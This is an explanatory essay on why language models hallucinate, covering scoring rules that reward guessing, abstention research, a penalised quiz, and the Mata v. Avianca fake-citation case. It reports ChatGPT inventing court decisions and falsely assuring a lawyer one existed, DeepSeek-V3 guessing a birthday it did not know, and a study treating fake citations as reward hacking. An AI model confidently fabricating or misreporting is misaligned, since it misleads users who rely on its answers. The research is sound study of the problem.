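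The singleton rate applies this to training data. It is the number of questions that the data answer exactly once, divided by the total number of training examples, N. Einstein's birthday appears in many places, while a private person's may appear only in an obituary. For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues prove that with a probability of at least 99%,

G ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where sr is the singleton rate and m is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question.

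Suppose 20% of the examples are singletons, there are 100 million examples, each person has 364 possible wrong birthdays, and calibration is perfect, so δ is 0. The second term is 2/364, or about 0.005, and the third is about 0.015, so the model's error rate must be at least 0.18. With one million examples, the third term grows to 0.118 and the bound falls to about 0.08. With 10,000, the bound is below zero. The third term allows for chance variation in the sample, so a smaller sample gives a weaker guarantee. This doesn't mean that models trained on less data make fewer errors.

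Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can get close to the bound. With the same 100 million examples, one method has an error rate of at most about 0.201. For arbitrary facts, then, the singleton rate nearly determines the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve.

The unavoidable errors are about people whose birthdays never appear in the training data. The singletons only indicate how common such people are, and a model may have memorised the singleton birthdays themselves. The rate is an average over questions asked as often as they come up in the training distribution. It will be much higher for someone who asks only about obscure people, and almost zero for someone who asks about the capitals of countries.

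### Tests of the singleton rate

An earlier and simpler version of the bound, by Kalai and the computer scientist Santosh Vempala, ignored questions and abstentions. Miao and Kearns tested this version in controlled settings in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025; journal version 2026). *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) summarises their result as showing that changes in the novelty of the training data drive hallucination as the theory predicts. But Miao and Kearns couldn't turn the bound into an equation, because the weights needed for the singleton rate and miscalibration varied considerably with the type of model, its size and the data. The theory therefore predicts the direction of the effect better than the error rate of any particular model.

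The older framework also defines hallucination oddly. Under its definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even if the statement is true (*Innovation*, 2026). The newer version avoids this by dividing texts into valid ones and errors.

References to books and articles are a harder case for the theory. Authors list their publications on web pages and CVs, and other people cite them, so few references should be singletons. Yet chatbots have been notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues point out that this doesn't contradict a lower bound, since errors can have other causes. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less well than a database. That is plausible, but the singleton rate then doesn't explain one of the best-known kinds of hallucination.

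A model may invent a reference because it cannot retrieve the real one, or because its training rewarded it for answering anyway. Kalai and colleagues name both causes but don't separate them experimentally. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) proposes to do so by comparing questions about obscure but real works with questions that have no answer. A model is about equally unable to answer both kinds, but an honest reply looks different in each case.

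### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

So far the theory covers only pretraining, and assistants go through much more training afterward. Post-training has reduced hallucination considerably, partly by removing popular misconceptions that models pick up from the web, and the mathematics doesn't rule out reducing it further. A developer could train a model to say "I don't know" whenever it lacks the fact, though the model would lose the calibration that pretraining produced.

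Kalai and colleagues think developers have too little incentive to do this, because most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and zero for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that always guesses when unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits its uncertainty. Even a random guess at a birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On the tenth, WildBench, another language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. An unhelpful reply scores 3 or 4, while a fair reply with some factual errors scores 5 or 6, so a made-up answer could score higher than "I don't know" there too. Giving no credit for "I don't know" can greatly affect rankings. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's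 o4-mini was slightly more accurate than its GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues tested how the scoring rule affects whether a simple precaution improves a model's score. Four leading models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, answered each SimpleQA question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, the precaution lowered every model's score, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 0.71 to 0.61. When each question came with a warning that wrong answers would in effect lose a point, the precaution raised every score, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 0.46 to 0.55. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected a change that made all four models more reliable.

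This shows that right-or-wrong marking gives developers a reason to prefer guessing, but not how many hallucinations result. OpenAI accepts in its summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. They influence which models and methods developers choose, but developers also have other goals. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored slightly lower than o4-mini on accuracy, the usual measure.

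The incentive may be more direct when developers train models on tasks with checkable answers, as many now do. If the reward is one for a correct answer and zero for anything else, training favours guessing over abstaining, however public leaderboards score answers.

### Penalties and confidence targets

Kalai and colleagues propose taking marks off for wrong answers, as several American and Indian examinations do or used to do. They set the penalty using a confidence target, t, and a model should answer only when its probability of being right is above t. A correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t).

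If a model has a probability c of being right, its expected score from answering is c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when c is greater than t. When the target t is 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25, or 3 (the first version of the paper mistakenly prints 2). An answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6, so the model should withhold it. An answer with an 80% chance has an expected score of 0.2, so the model should give it.

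| Chance of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

An examiner can create the same incentives without negative marks by awarding t points for "I don't know", where t is the confidence target. If t is 0.75 and a correct answer earns one point, an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.6 points on average, which is less than the 0.75 points for "I don't know".

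Research on hallucination often penalizes errors, but test designers have usually not stated the penalty in the question. Kalai and colleagues want each question to state it, a format they call an open rubric. Otherwise the question doesn't indicate how cautious the examiner wants the model to be, and no single level of caution is best for every examiner. If the question states the penalty, one model can do well at any penalty level by answering more freely when the penalty is low. The researchers also want existing tests to adopt this format, since a separate hallucination test has little influence alongside a dozen popular ones that reward guessing.

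Kalai and colleagues acknowledge an obvious gap in their proposal, which is that chatbot users hardly ever state a confidence target. The model then has to infer from the question how much harm an error could do. A wrong guess about an acronym usually does little harm, while a wrong figure for how many people a lift can carry may do a great deal. A model could learn to follow stated penalties perfectly and still misjudge the stakes when none are stated. The rule also divides answers into right, wrong and "I don't know", which leaves out replies such as "some time in autumn". And it works only if the model has some internal indication of how likely it is to be right.

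### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Some researchers think no remedy can eliminate hallucination completely. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) treat the truth as a computable function that assigns a correct output to every input, and count any model output that differs from it as a hallucination. They prove that no language model can learn every computable function, and conclude that any model used as a general problem solver will hallucinate.

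Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, give a short proof of this kind. It adapts the diagonal argument that the mathematician Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others:

1. List all possible models as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all possible inputs as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on.
2. For each number i, find what model hᵢ outputs when given input sᵢ.
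3. Define the correct answer to sᵢ as something different.

Every model on the list is now wrong about at least one input. Training a model further doesn't change this, because the list already contains every version of it. Nor does checking its answers with a second model, because the two together count as another model, and the list includes even models too complex to build today.

The proof is valid, but it defines "truth" as a function constructed to contradict the models. Facts such as birthdays and capital cities don't depend on a model's answers, so the proof can't establish how often a model will be wrong about them, or even that it must be. The proof also treats "I don't know" like any other output. If model hᵢ abstains on input sᵢ, the third step still defines the correct answer as something else, so the abstention counts as a hallucination.

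Mohsin and colleagues give a more natural example, the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given computer program will eventually stop or run forever. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case, so any model that always answers yes or no must be wrong in infinitely many cases. If it were wrong in only finitely many, a programmer could add a table of the correct answers to those cases and so solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

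Here too, the conclusion assumes that the system must answer. A system could run each program for a day, answer "yes" if the program stops and otherwise say "I don't know". It would never be wrong. Mohsin and colleagues reply, correctly, that refusing to answer reveals incompleteness, but an incomplete system need not state falsehoods.

Kalai and colleagues make the same point with a system made of a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It gives the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, and outputs "I don't know" for anything outside its range. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have only been pretrained. This is a little strong, since their theorem allows a base model with a large δ to avoid errors, although such a model would have failed to learn what pretraining teaches.

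*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) accepts that a model can avoid many supposedly inevitable errors by saying "I don't know". It also describes a result by Suzuki and colleagues that enough good data and suitable training can make the probability of hallucination as close to zero as one likes, even if the model still hallucinates on infinitely many inputs. People may almost never enter those inputs.

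Hallucination is avoidable, since a system can abstain on everything, but such a system would be useless. What matters, as *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) points out, is how many questions it can answer without error. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of what abstaining can withhold. Suppose a model has information that two countries held talks and that one of them wanted a trade agreement, but no information about the outcome. If it reports an agreement that cut tariffs by 15%, it has invented the answer. If it says it is uncertain about everything, it withholds the information it has. The best reply describes the talks and admits that the model doesn't know how they ended, though a user may find this less satisfying than the invented agreement.

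Getting a model to abstain is not especially hard. In *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, Hintsanen (2026) told three older OpenAI models to abstain when they lacked evidence. In a test of 50 questions, this instruction removed nearly all of their unsupported answers. Two of the models also refused one of the ten questions they had enough information to answer. With so few questions, this is only a rough indication of how often the instruction makes models refuse questions they could answer.

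Some tasks don't allow a model to abstain. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies algorithms that see examples from an unknown formal language and must keep producing strings that belong to it. For any rate of hallucination, the paper constructs a collection of languages for which no algorithm can achieve a lower rate, however small a part of the language it tries to cover. These languages are artificial, but the task is closer to helping a novelist or proposing new molecules than to answering a quiz, because it requires producing something new.

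### Which errors count against understanding

An invented birthday is poor evidence that a model fails to understand the world. Nothing about a person's work, character or family determines their birthday, so someone who understood everything else about Adam Kalai would still have to look his up. Birthdays have to be stored in a table, like LOOK-UP's data on falling objects, because no formula like EQUATION's can produce them. The arbitrary-facts theorem covers any method of learning from the examples, so it would also apply to a system with perfect understanding if that system had to match the distribution of its training text.

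Errors on questions with a pattern are more revealing. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, and other chatbots gave answers as high as 7. The theory attributes this to a poor model, meaning one that represents the problem badly. The network receives the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D.

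The theory has a simple proof for an older case of this kind. In the 1980s and 1990s, the leading language models predicted each word from only the previous two. After "completely out of", such a model can't use an earlier "she" or "he" to predict whether "her mind" or "his mind" comes next. If the two endings are equally common, the model will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it learns from. Present-day models use all the preceding text, so they have no trouble with this.

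Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested for errors that missing facts can't explain. They wrote descriptions that fit two similar scientists, added one fact that ruled out exactly one of them, and asked models to choose. In one illustration, the candidates are Einstein and Enrico Fermi, and the description says that the physicist did not formulate special relativity. A model may still choose Einstein because his name and the theory so often occur together. Across 2,925 questions, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%, depending on the model and its settings. Models made many of these errors even though they answered correctly when asked about the decisive fact on its own.

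Another of their examples is the question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking because the distance is short, but the car has to be there to be washed. On 500 everyday questions of this type, Gemini got 3.6% wrong and DeepSeek 36.4%, with GPT and Claude in between.

Hu and colleagues also offer a theorem that common associations in the training text can outweigh the evidence in the question. It adds little support, because it assumes that this evidence doesn't change which of the two candidates the model favours. The experiments, which are more convincing, show models failing to use information available to them. On an ability-based account, this is a failure of understanding, and it isn't obvious that more facts or a better marking scheme would fix it. The wide differences between models suggest that the failure isn't inherent in predicting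 text.

The birthday question also required understanding, because it included the condition "If you know". DeepSeek-V3 could be excused for not knowing the date, but not for giving one anyway. The theory explains why training might produce such a reply, but it doesn't establish whether the model had any internal sign that it was guessing. A model that had learned the birthday would probably have given the same date each time, so anyone who asked twice could have seen from the differing dates that DeepSeek-V3 was guessing.

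## A quiz that penalises wrong answers: whether models know what they do not know

To measure how often models guess, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Adam Kalai's birthday, a test has to score a wrong answer below no answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a quiz called AA-Omniscience that does this.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a quiz whose first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, science and the humanities. Software drew the questions from authoritative sources and dropped those that were ambiguous or too easy for leading models. Models answer from memory, without web search, and are told to answer only if they are confident. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place. A grading model marks "24.8" as correct, "25"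 as partly correct and "28.0" as wrong, and it counts an admission of uncertainty as an abstention.

### What the scores measure

A right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one. Abstentions and partly correct answers earn nothing. If c, i, p and a are the numbers of correct, incorrect, partly correct and abstained responses, and N is the number of questions, the three published figures are:

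- accuracy = c/N
- net score = 100 × (c − i)/N
- hallucination rate = i/(i + p + a)

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it excludes the questions the model answers correctly. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 30. Its hallucination rate is 10/40, or 25%, but only one in seven of its answers is wrong.

At the launch in November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, had a net score of 4.8. A program that abstained on every question would have come fourth. The best score is now 67, which Claude Fable 5.2 reached at its highest setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The two scores come from different sets of questions. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy, and the new version has 3,000. Since the change lowered most models'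 scores, the rise from 4.8 to 67 probably understates the improvement.

Claude Fable 5.2 has an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, so it gets about 12% of the questions wrong. About 87% of the answers it gives are right (79 of every 91). But of the 21% of questions it doesn't get right, it answers more than half wrongly instead of abstaining or giving a partly correct answer. The table compares it with three models from the launch, using the published figures and others calculated from them.

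| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, as a share of right and wrong answers | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16% | 22% | 42% | 26% | −6 |
| GPT-5, high setting (2025) | 39% | 49% | 44% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus (2025) | 36% | 31% | 54% | 48% | 4.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (2026, new questions) | 79% | 12% | 87% | 57% | 67 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate at the launch, less than a third of GPT-5's. Answers from the two models were still about equally likely to be right, because Haiku declined to answer more often but also answered far fewer questions correctly. Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Haiku, but its answers are far more likely to be right.

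The lowest hallucination rates today are 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, followed by 8% for LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. Models with rates this low could still differ greatly in how often their answers are right. In two examples with invented accuracies, a model that knows half the answers and has a rate of 4% gets 2% of all the questions wrong, so 96% of the answers it gives are right. A model that knows only 5% of the answers and has a rate of 8% gets 7.6% of the questions wrong, so most of the answers it gives are wrong, even though it rarely answers. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, its overall index of model intelligence counts accuracy and the hallucination rate separately and gives accuracy twice the weight.

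The net score combines the two using one fixed penalty for wrong answers. Losing one point for a wrong answer corresponds to a confidence target of 50% in Kalai and colleagues' scheme, so answering raises the expected score whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong. With a nine-point penalty, which corresponds to a target of 90%, Claude Fable 5.2's answers would score 79 − 9 × 12, or −29, less than the zero it would get by abstaining on everything. The invented model with 50% right and 2% wrong would score 32. Claude Fable 5.2 might abstain more if told about the higher penalty, so −29 isn't a forecast, but someone looking up a drug dose should not choose a model by its net score alone.

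The figures also do not measure the error rate in ordinary use, because the questions are deliberately hard and many assistants can search the web. Reliability varies by subject too. In the launch results of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Claude 4.1 Opus led in law and software engineering, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science.

### Detecting doubt

A model can abstain in the right places only if something inside it differs between the questions it can answer and those it can't. The most obvious candidate is the probability it gives to its answer, such as the 0.80 for "Canberra". *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four-option factual questions. GPT-4o's probabilities ranked its answers well, since a right answer had a higher probability than a wrong one about 90% of the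 time. But the probabilities were far too extreme. The model computes them from scores, which the researchers had to divide by 4.1 to calibrate the probabilities. With two options, this would turn a probability of 99% into 75%.

Some of this overconfidence comes from post-training. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, compared successive training stages of four families of open models. Training on preferences between answers raised the models' overconfidence on multiple-choice questions by about nine percentage points but barely changed their accuracy.

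Another method is to ask the model. Researchers can show it a question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and compare the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next token, a method called P(True). They can also ask the model to state its confidence in words or as a percentage, but *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) notes that such statements are often overconfident. Stated confidence and the confidence calculated from token probabilities don't measure quite the same thing. In the four models that Kumaran and colleagues studied, the two correlated only weakly, at about 0.3 to 0.4.

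Token probabilities are harder to use when the model writes its own answer, because it can express the same answer in many ways. Semantic entropy deals with this by measuring uncertainty about meanings instead of wordings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, have a model answer the same question several times and put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. In the simplest version, if p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group, the semantic entropy is

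H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

Suppose a model names the capital of France ten times, writing "Paris" four times, "It's Paris" three times and "France's capital Paris" three times. All ten answers mean the same thing, so their semantic entropy is zero. Counting each wording separately would give an entropy of 1.57 bits and suggest a good deal of uncertainty. Now suppose the model is asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib and answers "KRAS G12C", which is correct, six times and "KRAS G12D" four times. These answers differ by one letter but have different meanings, so they form two groups, with a semantic entropy of 0.97 bits. DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays form three groups and give 1.58 bits, the maximum for three answers.

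Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets. On average, a wrong answer had a higher semantic entropy than a right one about 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. P(True) and two other methods scored about 69% or 70%. The models were versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, all now old, and P(True) seemed to improve as models grew, so semantic entropy may have a smaller advantage today. It also takes more computation, because the model has to answer each question about ten times.

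The grouping step can also go wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. The method flagged a correct reply because it treated these as different answers. Longer texts, such as biographies written by GPT-4, require extra steps. Farquhar and colleagues split the biographies into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and then compared new answers to those questions.

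### From doubt to abstention

An outside observer may be able to detect doubt in a model that does not affect what the model writes. Psychologists make a similar distinction between monitoring, which is assessing one's own knowledge, and control, which is acting on that assessment.

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o uses its confidence to decide when to answer. They first made it answer 1,000 questions, and it got 63.7% right. They then repeated the questions with an option to abstain, and it abstained on 56.6%, got 30.0% right and got 13.4% wrong. Its confidence in the first round predicted its abstentions about ten times as strongly as any other factor they measured, including how hard the question was. This suggests that the model abstains when something like confidence falls below a threshold.

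But it didn't use the option well. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. If its answers would otherwise have stayed the same, it gave up about 340 right answers to avoid about 230 wrong ones. With one point for a right answer and minus one for a wrong one, its net score would have fallen from 27 to 17 per 100 questions. The instructions partly caused this by saying that some questions might have no correct option, when all of them did.

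To test whether low confidence causes abstention, the researchers edited the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B. They took 50 questions it had answered correctly, 25 with high confidence and 25 with low confidence, and calculated the difference in average activity between the two groups. Adding this difference in the middle layers should make the model more confident, and subtracting it should make the model less confident. The model abstained on 28.2% of questions without the edit, 7.0% with the largest addition, and 66.5% with the largest subtraction.

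The edit clearly affects abstention, but it may not act purely on confidence. The researchers chose the two groups by how far the probability of the best answer exceeded that of the abstention option, so the difference between the groups could include a plain tendency to pick the abstention option. In a statistical analysis, a shift of confidence from abstaining to answering accounted for 67% of the effect, but that shift is very close to the behaviour it is meant to explain.

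Even if the signal is confidence, it was a poor guide to whether Gemma's answers were right. The model's internal activity just before it answered separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance. Kumaran and colleagues also found no sign that the model used other information about which answers were correct. Gemma's problem was therefore more with monitoring than with control, because it acted on its confidence, which didn't match its knowledge well.

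### Circuits for answering and abstaining

Some models have information about whether a question can be answered but do not always act on it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, gave answerable and unanswerable questions to ten models with between 3 and 14 billion weights. Some of the unanswerable questions had no definite answer, and others came with a text that lacked the necessary information. Before a model wrote anything, the researchers took the score of the most likely token that would begin an answer and subtracted the score of the most likely token that would begin an abstention. About 98% of the time, the difference correctly predicted whether the model would answer. It was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models did register the problem, but on average it still favoured answering 27% of them.

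Nguyen and colleagues looked for the parts of each network responsible for this difference, using an algorithm that switched parts partly or fully off. Typically about 5% of the parts mattered. Those that make answering more likely tend to act in the earlier layers, and those that make abstaining more likely tend to act later, often too weakly to change the result. In one case, Qwen 3.5 4B answered an unanswerable question even though several late parts made abstaining more likely. A small classifier that used the activity of these parts chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the model did.

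A question about an obscure birthday is different because nothing in it reveals that it is unanswerable, so the model has to detect that it lacks the fact. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic described how this can fail in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, the model declined questions about people, but internal features that responded to familiar names suppressed that default. If the name was familiar but the requested fact wasn't, the model could invent an answer. Something similar may have happened with Adam Kalai, whose name appears on many papers that don't give his birthday, though nobody has shown that DeepSeek-V3 works this way.

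### Following a stated scoring rule

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in each question, which works only if a model compares its confidence with the stated target. Moon tested whether models do this on 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion weights. In the prompt, Moon told them to abstain if their probability of being correct was below a given figure, and stated how many points an abstention would earn.

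With a target of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the target from 50% to 90% barely changed the abstention rate, which fell by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the models abstained slightly less when the target was higher, although a higher target should make them abstain more.

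The models might have ignored the target because they had no good estimate of their own confidence, so Moon also told them the probability that a proposed answer was correct and asked whether to give it. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the target and 1 means following the rule exactly, the models scored 0.037. They only had to check which of two numbers was larger, so this is a failure of control. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did better at this but still hardly adjusted their abstentions to the target when answering questions themselves.

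Moon reports that the four leading models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment abstained more as the confidence target rose, but at targets of 75% and 90% all four still scored worse than if they had abstained every time. GPT-4o also abstained more at higher targets, but it abstained on 47% of the questions even when Kumaran and colleagues told it to answer if it was more than 10% confident. An increase in abstention can therefore be mostly a reaction to the prompt's wording.

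It also matters which answers a model withholds. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, checked this by making models guess after they had abstained. Without special instructions, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of factual questions and got 53% of those answers wrong. When told to say "I don't know" if uncertain, it answered only 29% and got 22% of those wrong, but it withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right. Zong and colleagues then asked it for a confidence level, stated the points for each outcome and added principles of honest communication. It answered 56% of the questions, got 35.5% of those wrong, and withheld only about a fifth of its right answers. Keeping the same number of answers, chosen by highest stated confidence, worked slightly better for this model, but the method of Zong and colleagues did better on average across three models.

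Software outside the model can also apply the threshold. Terven and colleagues trained a separate version of Qwen3-14B to judge the original model's answers and released only those it rated highly enough. On one set of trivia questions, switching to this filter from one based on P(True) raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the share of wrong answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second set of questions, the new filter still scored worse than always abstaining. Moon found the same weakness in a simpler filter. It worked on questions like those used to calibrate it but on others could do worse than always abstaining, and a user's questions may be unlike either set.

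### Knowing one's limits as a kind of understanding

A system can abstain whenever it lacks an answer without understanding the subject. LOOK-UP, the table of falling distances, does this by returning nothing for a time it doesn't contain. The formula EQUATION comes closer to understanding, yet it returns the same distance for a feather as for a stone, with no warning that it leaves out air friction.

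It helps to specify what is being understood, as Chen and colleagues advise. A model that abstains in the right places may understand which facts it can produce, which is different from understanding law or medicine. On an ability-based account, it would also have to judge reliably when to abstain on new kinds of questions, and the filters' trouble with unfamiliar questions shows how hard that is. On a model-based account, it would need an internal state that matches what it knows and affects what it does. Gemma's confidence seems to meet the second condition much better than the first.

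Recognising some limits does require understanding the subject. A physicist who can explain why EQUATION fails for a feather can also expect it to fail for a parachute. AA-Omniscience mostly tests recall of names, dates and numbers, so even a perfect score would reveal little about whether a model can recognise limits of this kind.

Zong and colleagues add that deciding whether to answer is partly a matter of norms. In their example, an injured person asks a friend how long they have to file a claim. A friend who has only watched television dramas about lawyers should say "I don't know", while one who has just filed a claim in the same court might reasonably answer. They also draw on Timothy Williamson's influential view in philosophy that people should assert only what they know. AA-Omniscience's scoring is more permissive, since it rewards an answer that is only slightly more likely to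 be right than wrong.

### Errors a model makes every time

Errors that a model makes consistently are hard to detect with any of these signals. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect only arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next. If a model recommends walking to the car wash ten times out of ten, its semantic entropy is zero, just as it is when the model correctly names the capital of France every time.

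The other signals may be no better, depending on why the error is consistent. If the training text repeats a misconception, the model is likely to give the false answer a high probability, and may well confirm it when asked whether it is true. The assistant in the online shop is more hopeful, because when asked a separate multiple-choice question, it often gave a different answer from the one it gave customers. Asking a model about its own answer can therefore expose a false statement that training has rewarded, but is less likely to expose one that the model learned from its training text.

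Calibration doesn't solve this problem, because even when a model's 95% confidence is well calibrated, we can't tell which 5% of those answers are wrong. In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues thought arbitrary errors were a main source of wrong answers, because a method that detects only arbitrary errors predicted mistakes in general so well. The published scores don't show how many of Claude Fable 5.2's errors are arbitrary.

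If a developer withholds every answer that changes when the model is asked again, this will remove many arbitrary errors but leave the consistent ones. Users would see fewer mistakes, but they could no longer find the remaining ones by asking again. They would have to check the answer against something that doesn't depend on the model, such as a document or a calculation. A second model is a weaker check because it has probably learned from much of the same text.

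## Invented court cases: what readers infer from a confident answer

Anyone with access to published court decisions can check whether a case exists, so invented cases should be among the easiest model errors to catch. In 2023, the New York lawyer Steven Schwartz looked for a case that ChatGPT had given him, couldn't find it, and still submitted it to a federal court. Judge P. Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) explains how this happened.

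### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because Mata had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Schwartz wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused that deadline. He normally worked in state courts, his firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases, and he assumed that ChatGPT was "like a super search engine".

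Schwartz's first prompt told ChatGPT to argue that the bankruptcy had this effect. ChatGPT agreed, without citing any cases. He then typed requests such as "provide case law in support", "show me specific holdings" and "show me more cases". None of these requests asked whether such cases existed, and in Castel's words, "the chatbot complied by making them up".

Six of the decisions were fake. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, listed three real judges, a docket number and a page in the Federal Reporter, which publishes federal appeals court decisions. The docket number and the page belong to other cases, and one of the judges sits on a different court. The opinion first describes a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese, but later describes the case as a claim by Anish Varghese, whom the airline had kept off an overbooked flight. Castel calls its legal analysis "gibberish".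 Another fake decision cites itself as a precedent.

Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief without reading any of the cases. Avianca's lawyers replied that they couldn't find most of them. The court couldn't either, and ordered LoDuca to produce copies. He and Schwartz then sent in excerpts that ChatGPT had written.

Schwartz testified that when he failed to find a case, he supposed it was unpublished or hard to get, and "just never thought it could be made up." The captions, the judges' names and the detailed facts had persuaded him. When a human lawyer writes a document, such details are good evidence that a case exists, because inventing them would take effort and nerve. A language model produces them as easily as any other text. But Schwartz had a motive to exaggerate his trust, and Castel rejected part of his account, finding that Schwartz had realised the cases were probably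 fake and avoided confirming it.

Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. It replied that the case "does indeed exist" and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main legal databases. He first said that this exchange was why he had been misled. Later he said that he had already suspected the truth, and that the reply confirmed that ChatGPT was answering "without regard for the truth", which is close to Frankfurt's definition of bullshit. Either way, the reply was nearly useless as a check. Models do have some internal signals of uncertainty, but ChatGPT's wording conveyed none.

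Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 between them. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge to whom ChatGPT had attributed a fake opinion. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, and indicated that he would have viewed the matter quite differently if the lawyers had admitted the mistake when Avianca first questioned the cases.

### How common invented cases are

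Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with invented material of this kind. It contained 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By 23 November 2026 it had 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Most involve people who represented themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to Nadia Hicks's *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026), written for the Free Law Project, a non-profit that publishes court records.

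The total is still growing, but more slowly. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first seven or eight weeks of the fourth. He credits the slowdown largely to better models and tools. The latest figures may rise as more cases come to light, but the decline had already begun in the spring.

These numbers don't measure how often chatbots invent cases. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes only decisions that discuss the use of AI, normally because the court found that someone had relied on invented material. It misses fakes that nobody noticed, and nobody knows how many accurate filings people have prepared with a chatbot. Charlotin thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered.

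In *A Typology of Typos*, Sobel, Liu and Park (2026) searched millions of legal filings from 2015 to 2025 for signs of invented citations and found no spike in citations that match no real case. One reason they give is that people already mistyped so many volume and page numbers that a few thousand invented citations could easily go unnoticed. The finding puts some limit on the size of the problem up to 2025, but these human errors also make a citation that matches no real case weak evidence that a machine invented it.

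### Looking up real sources

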